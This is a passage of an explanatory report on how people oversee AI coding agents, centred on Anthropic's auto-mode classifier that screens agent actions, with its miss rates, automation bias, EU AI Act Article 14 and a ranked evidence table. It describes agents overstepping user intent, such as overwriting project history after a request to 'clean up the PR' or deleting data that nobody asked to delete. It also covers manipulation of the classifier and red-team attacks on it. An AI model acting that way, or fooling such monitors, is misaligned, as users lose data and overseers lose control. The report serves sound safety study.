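The second stage removes nearly all the false alarms but more than doubles the misses. The full system is more lenient, but it also separates the two kinds of action better, with d′ rising from about 2.9 to 3.6. The 17% miss rate is imprecise because it represents about 9 of 52 cases, so the long-run rate could be anywhere from about 8% to 30%.

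In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly classified the action as authorised by the user. For example, it treated a request to "clean up the PR" (pull request) as permission to overwrite the project's history. In other cases, it took approval of one action as permission for a similar one.

The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's actions but not their results. Anthropic removes the results mainly because a web page or file could contain instructions meant to manipulate the classifier. In the disk clean-up, the classifier would receive the command that deletes `/srv/db-export-old` but not the list of database files inside. It could still block step six as a permanent deletion that the user hadn't clearly asked for.

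Screening can leave people with rarer and harder dangerous cases, depending on which actions they review. Suppose an agent takes 10,000 actions, 100 of them dangerous, and the classifier performs at its published rates. It blocks about 40 harmless actions and 83 dangerous ones. If a person reviews the blocked actions, two-thirds of those 123 are dangerous, and the low-prevalence effect should hardly matter. If the person instead reviews everything the classifier allowed, only 17 of 9,877 actions are dangerous, or about 1 in 580, compared with 1 in 100 before screening.

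Those 17 cases may also be harder to catch. Anthropic's testers were worse at catching commands the classifier had allowed than ones it had blocked. But the testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had no intentions for an agent to overstep. A real user knows what they meant by "clean up the PR", so they might easily catch a typical classifier miss if they looked at it. Asking "Did you want to replace the shared history?" would make better use of that knowledge than asking "Do you want to proceed?"

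In auto mode, when an action is blocked, the agent usually looks for a safer approach or asks the user. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, Claude Code returns to manual approval. The first prompts a user sees may then be for unusually dangerous actions, and may come after hours in which nothing needed their attention.

Wang and colleagues object that the same manipulation can fool both a language model and the model guarding it, and that no model can recover intentions the user never stated. Keeping tool results from the classifier partly addresses the first problem. In a tougher test, Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, attacked the classifier with invented cases. After Anthropic strengthened the classifier, its miss rate on these attacks fell from 12% to 7%. Anthropic warns that this is not the miss rate in ordinary use. Anthropic also ran or paid for most of the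 tests of its own product.

People may save time on prompts but create more work elsewhere. Anthropic reports that auto mode users at its business customers ship about 25% more pull requests. Because these users chose auto mode, the comparison can't show how much of the increase it caused, but somebody has to review any extra code that results.

The company still advises users to personally review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, meaning systems in live use. The administrator's server is in live use, so by this advice she should read the plan even with the classifier on. But a user who has spent months in auto mode may have little recent practice at reading plans.

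### The EU's rule on human oversight

The European Union's AI Act classes some AI systems as high-risk, such as those that screen job applicants or assess people for loans. Article 14 requires providers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output correctly, override it and stop it. They must also be able to remain aware that they may rely too much on its output, a tendency called automation bias.

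These duties were due to apply to uses such as hiring from August 2026. An amendment that entered into force in July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). An agent that frees disk space for a web shop would not normally count as high-risk, so Article 14 would not protect the administrator's customers.

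If Parasuraman and Manzey are right that instructions don't prevent automation bias, a provider could meet the awareness requirement by adding a warning to the manual without changing how people review. But the article also requires effective oversight, which would give a regulator grounds to ask for catch rates and false rejection rates. For systems that remotely identify people from their faces or other biometric data, the Act generally requires two competent people to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it. The mixed results on paired searching make it hard to say how much the second person adds.

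### Strength of the evidence

The table ranks the remedies by the strength of the evidence that they would stop more bad plans or commands. "Never" marks remedies that no study described here has tested on AI agents' plans or commands.

| Remedy | Strength | Main evidence | Tested on agents' plans or commands? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier screens first | Fairly strong | Blocked 89% of planted commands and 83% of 52 real cases, in the seller's own tests | Yes |
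| Reviewer judges first | Moderate | Less overreliance among 199 people choosing ingredients | Only related questions about AI writing plans, with unclear results |
| Planted tests | Moderate | More rare letters found, with no gain for a type never planted | Never |
| Display of effects and assumptions | Mixed | Fewer errors accepted in large mazes, but no more caught by 12 people checking an agent | Yes, on finished tasks |
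| Accountability | Mixed | Fewer errors among students, no clear effect on pilots | Never |
| Training with failures | Weak | Fewer omission errors among 24 people, but no fewer commission errors | Never |
| Checks at chosen points | Weak | Saved time for 48 people, with no measure of errors caught | Yes, with a simulated agent |
| Requests chosen by risk | Weak | Stopped attacks in controlled experiments that did not measure human review | Yes, but not with human reviewers |
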